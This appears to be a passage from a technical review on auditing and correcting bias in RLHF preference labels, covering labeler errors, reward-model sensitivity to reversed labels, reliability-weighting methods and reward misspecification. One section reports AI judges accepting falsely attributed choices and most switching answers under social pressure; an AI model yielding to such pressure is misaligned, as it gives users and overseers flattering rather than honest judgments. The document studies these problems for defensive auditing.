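In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether labelers would notice if the software recorded the wrong choice. The test adapted a psychology experiment on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After half of the choices, a new page showed one answer by itself, labeled as the worker's choice, and asked why they had chosen it. On four of these ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

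Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. Of their explanations for the missed swaps, 42 matched the answer on the page, 69 matched the answer they had really chosen, and 71 were too vague to tell. One participant praised a swapped answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

The experiment suggests that asking labelers to confirm or explain their choices would miss most recording errors, and that a plausible explanation is poor evidence for a label. It does not show that 91% of labels are arbitrary, since the software recorded each label before the swap. Participants also couldn't see the two answers side by side when they gave their reasons, whereas labelers on many platforms can.

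Wu also tested fifteen AI judges on 200 pairs, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind current models. After each judge had chosen an answer and given reasons, a follow-up message calmly thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine judges accepted the false choice in at most 1.5% of cases, while the other six did so in 4% to 33%. Most could look back at their own reasoning. When Wu had them choose without giving reasons, four accepted the false choice significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

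Social pressure had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the judge's choice but called the other answer much better and asked the judge to reconsider, the median judge switched 91% of the time. An AI labeler that sees only the prompt and two answers faces no such pressure, but one that also sees a developer's or user's opinion might.

### Why accuracy hid the damage

In a third experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the altered data. The reward margin is the average amount by which the preferred answer outscores the rejected one on unaltered test pairs. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the margin for a model with 86 million parameters, but it took 33% to halve it for a model with 2 billion.

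The accuracy of the smaller model fell much less. To see why, suppose labelers pick A with probability p and someone reverses a random fraction s of the labels. The share favoring A becomes

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

With a true reward gap of 1, p is 73%. Reversing 30% of the labels lowers the share to 59%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.37. The table compares this calculation with the measured loss of accuracy:

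| Labels reversed | Fitted gap when the true gap is 1 | Measured drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 0.57 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 0.37 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Accuracy measures only whether the preferred answer has the higher score. With enough data, the preferred answer still scores higher until half the labels are reversed. In practice, accuracy falls sooner because small gaps between scores are harder to learn.

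New errors and new correct rankings can also cancel out in the accuracy figure. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes probably come from randomness in training rather than the reversed labels.

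A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful, because halving every score leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. Wu therefore also had the reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the chosen answers improved on random picks, and at 50% they were no better than random. Yet even the worst reward model gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Wu judged quality with the reward model trained on unaltered labels, so any bias in those labels counts as correct in this test.

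It also matters which labels are wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. People are least reliable on close pairs, but when unsure they still get many of them right by chance, whereas Wu reversed every label in the chosen group.

Statistical tests can detect this kind of damage by comparing the reward model with one trained on clean labels. In Wu's experiment, such a test detected the damage in 64% of runs when 10% of the labels were reversed, and in every run when 20% were. Few companies have a clean version of their dataset, so a practical alternative is to check whether the margin falls from one batch of labels to the next. More difficult pairs also reduce the margin, so the auditor should compare batches with the same mix of pairs.

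### Drift during a shift

Changes in a labeler's accuracy are easiest to see when every item has a correct answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined a dataset in which 2,571 people each labeled 200 images, with ten attention checks along the way. One person, who passed six of the checks, was nearly perfect for the first 120 images and then got much worse. Another, who passed eight, improved at first, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. These cases show that a labeler can pass most attention checks without being consistently accurate. They don't show how common such drift is, because the researchers picked these people for their changing accuracy.

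For preference labels, the auditor could mix in pairs with an undisputed better answer and plot accuracy on them over the session. Fatigue may also show up as longer runs of identical labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of texts. Their average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the first batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, though the trend was clear for only two of the three.

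Runs in preference data are easier to interpret if the software randomizes which answer appears on the left. A labeler who reads both answers should then pick each side about equally often, and their runs of same-side picks should average two in length. An average of 2.5 would mean they repeat the previous side 60% of the time. This check would miss a tired labeler who always picks the longer answer, because the longer answer also changes sides at random.

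Repeated items can show whether a labeler's standard has shifted in one direction. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, two annotators each unknowingly relabeled 80 items and kept the same label on 61 and 67 of them. Noise should move labels in both directions equally often, while a rising standard should move them mostly one way. One annotator changed three items to "annoying" and four away from it, which suggests noise. The other made only two changes involving "annoying", both to that label, which is too few to tell because even two changes in the same direction give p = 0.5.

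### A hypothesis about labelers under strain

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress could change labelers' preferences in a consistent direction. For example, someone who has spent weeks reading about abuse and suicide might come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user over answers that suggest practical help. The paper includes a plan to test this hypothesis but has no results yet. Most of the evidence that this kind of work harms people comes from content moderation, not from comparing AI answers.

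Even a small shift can matter if it pushes labels in the same direction, because it does not average out. Suppose 20% of labels come from strained labelers, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. A pair of answers that would have split the labels 50/50 now splits them 53/47 in favor of the comforting one, which adds 0.12 to the reward gap. In an idealized version of reinforcement learning, this multiplies the odds that the trained model gives the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With λ = 0.1, the factor is 3.3.

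Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- The longer labelers have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
- Trained models show the comforting style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral ones.
- Models trained with different labelers under different working conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer more validation relative to practical redirection when a user is distressed.
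- On borderline safety prompts, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, affected models more often offer support instead of a stock refusal.

The proposed pilot would use 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety cases. Three versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, would answer each prompt five times, and software would measure features such as how early a validating sentence appears. The researchers set thresholds in advance. Automatic classifications must agree with reference labels at a kappa above 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Numerical measures need an intraclass correlation, a similar index of agreement, above 0.7. A difference between models counts only if it exceeds 0.3 standard deviations and remains significant after correction for multiple tests.

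Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that even a positive result would not show that strain caused the difference. The three versions differ in their training data and methods, and GPT-4o rather than people provided the preference ratings for the new comparisons used to train one of them. Only the first prediction concerns labelers directly, and testing it requires records that companies keep private.

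A company could test whether exposure to distressing material changes labelers' choices by randomly varying how much of it they see in their normal work, then giving everyone the same comparison pairs. If exposure changed choices by 15 percentage points, about 175 independent labels per group would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a 3-point change would take about 4,400 per group. Labelers who work under the same conditions may shift together, so the number needed could be much higher. Deliberately adding distressing material would need ethical review.

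### Tracing a bias to individual labels

An auditor who suspects a particular bias may want to know which labels carry it. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how the reward model would change if one training label counted slightly more. They measure the effect on a small validation set of trusted comparisons. The influence of label d is

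I(d) = −gᵥᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

Here g_d is the gradient of the training penalty for label d, which is the direction of parameter change that raises that penalty fastest. The gradient of the validation penalty is gᵥ, and H describes how the total training penalty curves as the parameters change. If I(d) is positive, giving the label more weight would worsen the model's predictions on the trusted comparisons, so the label is worth rechecking. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is infeasible for a large model, so Min and colleagues approximate it and compress the gradients.

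They tested the method on 15,000 comparisons after changing 6.6% of the labels to favor longer answers. The validation set contained only pairs in which the better answer was concise. A randomly chosen altered label had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unaltered one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For labels changed to favor flattering answers, the figure was 71%. Other scoring methods reached about 60%.

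The method also found errors in the original data. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. But they judged 38 of the suspicious labels to be correct and 15 to be ties, so the scores are better suited to choosing labels for review than to deleting them automatically.

The choice of validation set largely determines what the method finds. If every trusted comparison favors the concise answer, a label that favors a long answer looks harmful even when the extra length is useful. Adding trusted pairs in which the longer answer is better would make the test fairer, but may make it worse at detecting length bias. Min and colleagues found that their concise set worked better than the full validation set. As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With comparisons from another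 dataset, the 80% fell to 62%.

### Whether a fitted bias lasts

Suppose a company estimates each labeler's learning bias in January and wants to correct for it in March. The estimate is useful only if the bias is still there. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues had people do learning tasks twice, five weeks apart (*Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, 2023). In one task, 69 people chose between pictures with fixed chances of winning or losing money. In the other, 47 people chose between two shapes, and the better shape changed from time to time.

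The researchers fitted separate learning rates for gains and losses, along with the inverse temperature β. They then simulated people whose parameters never changed and fitted them twice in the same way. The correlations between the two sets of estimates were:

| Task | Parameter | Real people | Simulated stable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chances | Learning from gains | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Fixed chances | Learning from losses | 0.21 | 0.86 |
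| Fixed chances | Inverse temperature | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Changing chances | Learning from gains | about 0 | 0.59 |
| Changing chances | Learning from losses | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Changing chances | Inverse temperature | 0.61 | 0.90 |

Fitting error explains why the simulated correlations are below 1, but not why the real ones are so much lower. Schaaf and colleagues conclude that people's learning had changed between sessions. Mood may explain a little of this, since people in the first task learned more from losses when stressed and less when happy. People may also have switched strategies, which would change the parameters fitted by a model with fixed learning rates.

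With a correlation of 0.21 and the same spread both times, someone whose learning rate for losses was 0.20 above average in January should be only about 0.04 above average in March. Adjusting their March labels for the full January bias would greatly overcorrect them.

Practice can also change the average bias across people. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, biases toward acting when rewards were at stake and holding back when punishments were at stake shrank noticeably between the first session and one three days later. A labeler's first day may therefore be a poor time to measure bias. However, *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* found that the strength of people's confirmation bias was moderately stable between a pain task and a mental-effort task. Stability seems to depend on the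 bias and the task, and preference labeling differs from all of these tasks. A simple habit such as favoring the left-hand answer may last longer than a learning rate.

The company can check whether each labeler's bias is stable by estimating it separately from the labels of two periods and correlating the two sets of estimates across labelers. Simulating labelers whose bias never changes, with the same number of labels in each period, shows how high the correlation could be. If the real correlation is much lower, the company should estimate the bias again for each period, or correct only for the group average.

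| Test | What it detects | What passes unnoticed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat pairs after a delay | Random clicking, unstable choices | Steady biases, or instability hidden by memory | Labeler codes and at least 15 to 20 repeats each |
| Reword the question | Sensitivity to wording | Biases that don't depend on wording | Versions that people agree are equivalent |
| Swap the order of the answers | Position effects | Biases toward length or tone | The order shown each time |
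| Secretly swap the recorded choice | Whether labelers would notice recording errors | Whether the original choice was sound | Consent, debriefing and an altered interface |
| Reverse some labels and retrain | How much label error the reward model tolerates | Errors already in the original labels | Several training runs and clean test pairs |
| Track accuracy and runs over a session | Fatigue and careless clicking | Changes in taste on disputed pairs | Time stamps and pairs with an undisputed answer |
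| Vary exposure to distressing material | Shifts in preference under strain | Strain that affects every group equally | Random assignment and exposure records |
| Compute influence scores | Labels that conflict with trusted comparisons | Biases that the trusted comparisons share | The reward model and at least 50 trusted pairs like the training data |
| Fit each bias in two periods | Whether a labeler's bias lasts | A lasting preference mistaken for a bias | Enough labels per person in both periods, and simulated stable labelers |

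## Correcting for bias and noise without removing real preferences

Once an auditor has found a bias in the labels, the most direct correction is to fit it as a separate term and leave that term out of the reward. This works for position, which the auditor has assumed to have no value. For length, people would first have to agree on how much of the effect is bias. Other corrections seem to avoid that argument, but each one makes an assumption of its own:

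| Correction | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract a measured bias | Fits the bias as its own term and drops it from the reward | The factor has no value, and the data vary it separately |
| Lower β for suspect labels | Weakens the influence of choices that look biased | A judge can recognize a biased choice |
| Estimate each labeler's reliability | Ignores random labelers and inverts reversed ones | Labelers share one set of values, and most are reliable |
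| Retrain labelers or reword the question | Makes the labels fit the labeler model better | The change affects how people answer, not what they value |

### Lowering β for suspect labels

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every label its own β. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and then

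β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

Here θ is a threshold and k sets how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β drops from 0.95 for a label with D = 0.3 to 0.05 for one with D = 0.5.

D depends on the answer the labeler chose. In a well-known psychology problem, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. The second cannot be more likely, but most people pick it. A label for the second answer would get a low β, while a label for the first would keep a high one.

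The experiments used two sets of questions designed to trigger such errors. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to two answers, the correct one and the one a biased person would give. They then simulated the labels, with three choosing the biased answer for every one choosing the correct answer. After training a reward model on these labels and a language model on its scores, they measured how often the language model answered correctly:

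| Training | BRU | CogBias |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | about 41% | 42.4% |
| β = 1 for every label | 9.9% | 1.8% |
| β set by the judge | 49.2% | 67.6% |

BRU had only 21 test questions, so the improvement over the original model on BRU could be due to chance. The improvement on CogBias was clear, and accuracy there was still 53.5% with five biased labels for every correct one.

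To see how a minority of labels can win, take one question with three biased labels and one correct label. Keep β at 1 for the correct label and lower it for the other three. The best-fitting reward gap is then:

| β for the biased labels | Fitted result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Biased answer ahead by 1.10 |
| 0.5 | Biased answer ahead by 0.58 |
| 0.33 | Tie |
| 0.1 | Correct answer ahead by 1.64 |

The correct answer wins once its label has more than three times the β of each of the others. Lowering β equally for all four labels would not help, because the biased answer would still have the majority. Horter and colleagues also found in training that fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all failed, as did a β based only on how likely the question was to trigger bias (9.4% correct on BRU).

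The judge's scores therefore determine which answer wins. The labels favored the wrong answer three to one on every question, so the model could have learned the right one only from those scores. The results for individual biases support this. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for all 21 biases that the judge recognized over 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four that it recognized at close to chance. A model trained on the judge's choices alone, without labels, might have done just as well.

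Lowering β also can't reverse a bias that everyone shares. The fit still treats a biased label with a low β as weak evidence for the biased answer, and it can favor the other answer only if someone chose it. The simulated data always included at least one label for the other answer.

Even when the correction ranks the answers correctly, it can badly misestimate the gap between them. In the Berlin Wall example, 73% of labelers picked the longer answer. Suppose the judge flags all of those choices, so they get a β of 0.1 while the others keep a β of 1. The fitted reward is then 1.75 higher for the short answer. If length bias adds 1.2 to the log-odds, labelers really prefer the short answer by 0.2. If it adds only 0.5, they prefer the long answer by 0.5. The labels and the judge's flags could be the same in both cases, so the correction would give 1.75 in both. Subtracting a measured bias would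 give the right gap in each case if the measurement was right.

The method's setup also relied on known answers. Horter and colleagues used 20 labeled examples of each bias in CogBias to correct the judge where it was systematically wrong, and they chose the values of k and θ that best separated correct answers from biased ones. A question about how warm a reply should be has no known correct answer to use in either step. They acknowledge that letting an AI model overrule what people said risks paternalism, but reply that they do so only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. That defense is reasonable for the Linda problem, but no such research shows that preferring a comforting reply is a mistake.

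### Estimating each labeler's reliability

Another approach looks for unreliable people instead of suspect choices. TriTrust-PBRL, the method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learns one reward for everyone and a trust value α for each labeler, which plays the role of β and can be negative. After each comparison of A and B, the method changes α in proportion to

(y − σ(α · gap)) · gap

where y is 1 if the labeler chose A and 0 if they chose B, σ is the logistic function, and the gap is how much higher the current reward model scores A. Suppose the gap is 1 and α is 0, so that the model expects a 50% chance of A. A reliable labeler who picks A 73% of the time pushes α up by 0.23 on average. A reversed labeler, who picks A 27% of the time, pushes it down by 0.23. A random labeler doesn't push it either way, and if their α has drifted up to 0.5, the average push is −0.12, back toward zero.

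Reliable labelers thus get positive trust, random ones get trust near zero, and reversed ones get negative trust. A negative α turns a reversed labeler's choices into useful evidence, while a filter would discard them.

All of this depends on the reward model having the correct sign, which the labels cannot guarantee because of the sign symmetry. TriTrust-PBRL starts with every score at zero and equal trust in every labeler, so the larger group of labelers determines the direction of the first update. Later updates reinforce that direction because labelers who agree with the reward gain trust, which gives them more influence over it.

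In simulations, the method got the direction right in all 200 runs with three reliable labelers and one reversed, but never with one reliable labeler and three reversed. Across every possible mix of ten labelers, it was right about 99% of the time when reliable labelers outnumbered reversed ones, and close to chance when the two were equal in number. When it started from large random scores, it was right in only 36% of runs with three reliable labelers and one reversed.

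The researchers then trained simulated robots on four control tasks, again with simulated labelers. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target, with one of four labelers giving reversed preferences, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. A method that filters out suspicious labels succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and weighting all labelers equally gave a success rate near zero. TriTrust-PBRL also did best on a door-opening task and a running task with a reversed labeler. Its advantage was smaller when the fourth labeler answered at random instead.

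The fourth task, walking, showed how much information a reversed labeler can provide. With two reliable labelers, two random ones and one reversed, the robot scored 533 after 500 comparisons. Replacing the reversed labeler with another random one lowered the score to 263.

Shejole and colleagues estimate rewards and reliabilities by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current estimates to calculate a weight κ for each comparison, which makes the logistic formula easier to fit. The second updates each labeler's reliability and then the rewards. Write d for the reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. The update for a labeler is

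β = Σd / (2 · Σκd²)

Every labeler's β starts at 0.8. If a labeler judges 100 pairs, each with a gap of 1, and picks the better item 73 times, then Σd is 73 − 27 = 46, κ is about 0.237, and the new β is 0.97, ignoring a small penalty that pulls β toward zero. Further rounds bring β close to 1. A labeler who picks the better item 50 times gets a β of zero, and one who picks it 27 times gets a negative β.

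Shejole and colleagues tested their method on real people's judgments. One dataset has about 250,000 comparisons of which of two faces is older, which they could check against actual ages. The method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for ordinary Bradley-Terry. The dataset's creators had already removed careless workers, which probably left little to correct. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers, ordinary Bradley-Terry got much worse but their method did not. But in simulations with few comparisons and no reversed workers, ordinary Bradley-Terry did better because it had fewer quantities to estimate.

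*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers a "ground-truth" label for each pair, and scales the training updates accordingly. One of its two datasets does not record who gave each label, so the researchers used each label's position in the list as a proxy for the annotator's identity, which they say may add noise.

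### How a minority comes to look unreliable

These methods treat disagreement with the shared reward as a defect in the labeler. That makes sense when labelers are judging the age of a face, but on questions of value it can remove a minority's real preferences.

Suppose labelers compare blunt and gentle feedback on an essay. Seventy percent prefer blunt feedback by 1, and thirty percent prefer gentle feedback by 1. Blunt feedback would then win 59% of the labels, and ordinary training would fit a gap of 0.37, which reflects some of the disagreement. Both TriTrust-PBRL and the method by Shejole and colleagues would fit the labels better by giving the minority a reliability of −1. The gap would then rise to 1, because a reliability of −1 turns every vote for gentle feedback into evidence for blunt feedback.

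Most minorities disagree with the majority only about some things. The table shows the reliability these methods would assign to a labeler who is as careful as everyone else but has opposite values on some of the pairs. It assumes that the reward follows the majority and that every gap is 1.

| Share of pairs on which values differ | Agreement with the fitted reward | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
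| None | 73% | 1 |
| One fifth | 64% | 0.57 |
| Half | 50% | 0 |
| All | 27% | −1 |

In the third row, the model gives the labeler's answers no weight, even on factual questions where their judgment is as good as anyone's. If people like this labeler are rare in the workforce but common among users, the reward model will misrepresent the users even though its data appears cleaner.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* acknowledges in its impact statement that inverting a dissenter's labels is appropriate only if everyone shares an objective, and that otherwise it could override valid minority preferences. Asking people the same questions again won't distinguish labelers who systematically reverse their answers from those who sincerely disagree, since both are equally consistent.

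Pairs with an undisputed answer are more useful because someone who misread the instructions or wants to sabotage the data will probably get many of them wrong, while someone with unusual tastes should get them right. An auditor could therefore estimate reliability from those pairs alone and never allow it to be negative on questions of value. This would change the published methods, and it still assumes that people who are careful about facts are also careful about tone.

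### Changing how people answer

Developers can try to make people's answers fit the model instead of adapting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery game like the one described earlier. Participants first learned what everything in the game was worth, then compared short routes. The researchers wanted them to judge either by summed reward (what the vehicle earned along the route) or by regret (how far its moves fell short of the best ones).

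They tried displaying the relevant number beside each route, teaching people to calculate it, and rewording the question. To encourage judgments by summed reward, for example, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". The last two columns give the share of choices that matched the intended rule:

| Change | Intended rule | People (changed / control) | Control | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
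| Display the number | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the number | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Teach the rule | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
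| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the number requires knowing the true reward, so only teaching and rewording are practical. Teaching had large effects on summed reward, but teaching regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because the calculation tired people out. Rewording had a smaller effect, and only for summed reward. In another experiment with random teleportation, a question meant to encourage a third rule instead moved people toward regret.

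The evidence from the teaching experiments is weaker than the number of labels suggests. Each group gave about 500 labels, but these came from only ten people, and the significance tests treated each label as a separate observation. Comprehension and attention checks also removed 19 of the 49 people in the first teaching experiment. They removed nine of the 19 people in the control group but only one of the 11 taught regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

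Better conformity did not always produce a better reward, either. People taught to use summed reward followed it closely, yet the rewards learned from their labels led to good driving less often than the rewards learned from the control group's labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to ambiguities in summed-reward labels, such as whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step.

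A more serious worry is that training changes the preferences it is supposed to help measure. Afterward, the researchers asked participants how often they had agreed with the rule, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Those taught regret averaged 6.3, while those taught summed reward averaged 4.2. Many in the summed-reward group were apparently applying a rule they didn't fully believe in, so their labels reflected the training as much as their own judgment. The experiments could not show whether training changes people's values, because the game supplied the values participants used.

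For preference labels, it helps to distinguish instructions about how to judge from instructions about what to prefer. Asking labelers to read both answers and imagine a user who asked only for the year clarifies the question, but telling them that short answers are better gives them the preference their labels were meant to measure. A company could check whether its training has this unwanted influence by leaving a random group of labelers untrained and comparing them with the trained labelers on questions that the training should not affect.

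### Deciding what to do with a suspected bias

Whether to correct a label depends partly on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that labelers may be there to extend the designers' judgment, in which case designers can overrule a label they think is wrong. But if the labels are evidence about what is harmful or what a community believes, a label the designers dislike may be a reason to change their minds, and correcting it because they dislike it would defeat the purpose of collecting it.

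With that settled, an auditor could use the following rule. It combines the tests described so far and is a proposal, not established practice.

- Correct the labels when the written assumptions say that a factor has no value, the data vary it separately, and the fit recovers its effect from simulated labelers. Position will often qualify. The correction should subtract the effect. Giving labels less weight is better suited to noise, such as random clicking on pairs with an undisputed answer.
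- Collect different data when two explanations fit equally well and an affordable set of labels could separate them. If long answers are always better explained, add padded ones. If a labeler may be either reversed or a dissenter, add undisputed pairs.
- Model groups separately when repeated labels show persistent disagreement, both sides do well on undisputed pairs, and they differ mainly on questions of value.
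- Leave the question unresolved when most people decline to choose, or when the result depends on an assumption that reasonable people dispute.

A company that models groups separately must still choose whom to serve. One method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains the language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can select a single target and discard other acceptable answers. Where possible, the company could keep several reward models and choose between them based on the user's request.

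A reward model scores every answer, so a developer cannot leave a question unresolved just by removing the disputed pairs from the training data. If the dispute is about length, the model would still score long answers according to what it learned from other pairs. The developer could instead label the disputed pairs as ties, which makes the training penalty smallest when both answers score the same. But a tie is also a judgment about length, so the developer should record that it chose this judgment and that the original labels did not determine it.

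## Judging whether the remaining ambiguity changes the trained model

Even after correction, several reward functions will usually fit the labels equally well. If they all lead to the same trained model, the ambiguity does no harm. To check this, the auditor can optimize a separate model for each reward function and compare the models' behavior. Making this check a routine part of auditing preference labels is a proposal, but much of the theory behind it already exists.

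### Why the scale of the reward matters

Developers usually train the language model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known solution to this problem, which assumes that training finds the best possible model:

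π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / λ) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to a prompt, π(y) is the trained model's probability, and r(y) is the reward. Z is the number that makes the trained model's probabilities sum to 1.

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the trained model, because it multiplies every exponential term, and therefore Z, by the same factor. Changing the scale of the rewards can make it favor the better answer more or less strongly. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and λ is 0.5. With a reward gap of 1, the odds of the better answer become exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4 to 1, so the trained model gives it 88% of the time. Doubling the gap to 2 raises the odds to about 55 to 1, or 98% of the time.

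Misjudging the noise in the labels changes this scale. If developers set β to 1 when their labelers' true β is 2, the fit doubles every reward gap. A company that replaced hurried labelers with careful ones but kept the same β would therefore optimize its model more strongly, even if both groups had the same values.

Developers can cancel a scale error shared by all rewards by changing λ, since doubling both the rewards and λ leaves the formula unchanged. They may do this without realizing it when they adjust λ until the outputs look right. But no single λ can fix a scale that differs between topics. If β is 2 for medical questions and 1 for poems, and one answer is better by 1 in both, the trained model gives that answer 98% of the time in medicine and 88% in poetry. The scale also matters when developers add another reward, such as 1.5 points for passing a safety check. If labelers prefer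 an answer by 1 but it fails the check, it loses when the fitted gap is 1 and wins when the gap is 2.

### Comparing rewards that fit equally well

In an earlier example, the better explained answer was also the longer one in every pair, so any weights for explanation and length that summed to 1.3 fitted the labels equally well. For three of these fits, the table shows how often the trained model would choose each of two long answers over a short one, calculated from the formula with λ = 0.5. The starting model gives both answers in each comparison equally often.

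| Weight on explanation | Weight on length | Chooses a long, well-explained answer | Chooses a long, padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0 | 93% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 93% | 83% |
| 0 | 1.3 | 93% | 93% |

The three models behave identically on the kind of pair that labelers judged and very differently on padded answers, which no labeler saw. This difference matters little if the starting model almost never pads its answers, because the formula then has little padding to amplify.

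With a neural reward model, the auditor can't write down the alternatives directly. The auditor can find some by adding a small term to the training objective that favors a higher or lower weight on length, then keeping the reward models that still predict held-out labels about as well as the original. Training from different random starts can produce more. Several random starts could all settle on the same weight for length, though, so it seems important to search deliberately in the directions that the analysis on paper left open.

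Running full reinforcement learning on every candidate reward would take a lot of compute. The auditor can approximate the results by sampling, say, 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and reweighting them with the formula for each reward. They can then compare average length, the rate of factual errors, or how often the model agrees with a user's mistake. This approximation misses answers that the starting model rarely writes but that long training might find, so a few full runs are still worthwhile.

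### Which errors in the labeler model do no harm

The candidates should also include rewards inferred under different labeler models, since the auditor's model is certain to be somewhat wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out which of these errors are harmless. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's actions, and learning from a preference label is a simple case with one decision and two possible actions.

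Suppose an observer assumes that people follow a behavioral model f when they really follow g. The observer infers a reward that would produce the observed behavior under f. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define f as robust to this mistake, up to an error ε, if four conditions hold:

1. Every reward the observer could infer is within ε of the true one.
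2. The same would hold if people really followed f.
3. People who follow g never behave in a way that is impossible under f.
4. f and g are different models.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how closely the inferred reward must match the true one. Under a strict standard, both must rank all policies in the same order. The usual noisy model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to tasks with many steps, still meets this standard if β is wrong, but not if anything else in the model is wrong. A wrong β only rescales the inferred reward, which doesn't change the ranking.

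Under a looser standard, the inferred reward only has to have the same best policies as the true reward. The noisy model then tolerates any pattern of mistakes in which every action has some chance of being chosen and the best actions remain the most likely. For example, if labelers value A more than B by 1 and a length bias adds 0.5 in favor of B, they still choose A more often, and the inferred reward correctly favors A. If the bias adds 1.5, the inferred reward favors B. A model that assumes people never make mistakes doesn't tolerate errors under either standard.

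The result on β is consistent with the example in which doubling the gap moved a model from 88% to 98%, because Skalse and Abate rank policies by reward alone, with no penalty for moving away from a starting model. Without that penalty, the best policy gives the better answer every time, however small the gap.

Even a small error in the assumed discount factor can do great damage. In a version of an example by Skalse and Abate, an agent can finish a task directly for a reward of 0 or take a detour with an immediate reward of −5. The person being observed multiplies rewards by 0.91 for each step of delay, values the detour at −5 and tends to avoid it. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.90 could infer that starting the detour gives a reward of −905 and finishing it, one step later, gives 1,000. These rewards fit the person's behavior perfectly, because at 0.90 the detour is worth −905 +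 900 = −5. But an agent that plans with these rewards and the person's real factor of 0.91 would value the detour at −905 + 910 = 5 and take it.

Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however close the two discount factors are. They measure the error with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank policies identically and 1 when they rank them in exactly the opposite order. They show that any error in the discount factor makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds if the observer is slightly wrong about the effects of people's actions.

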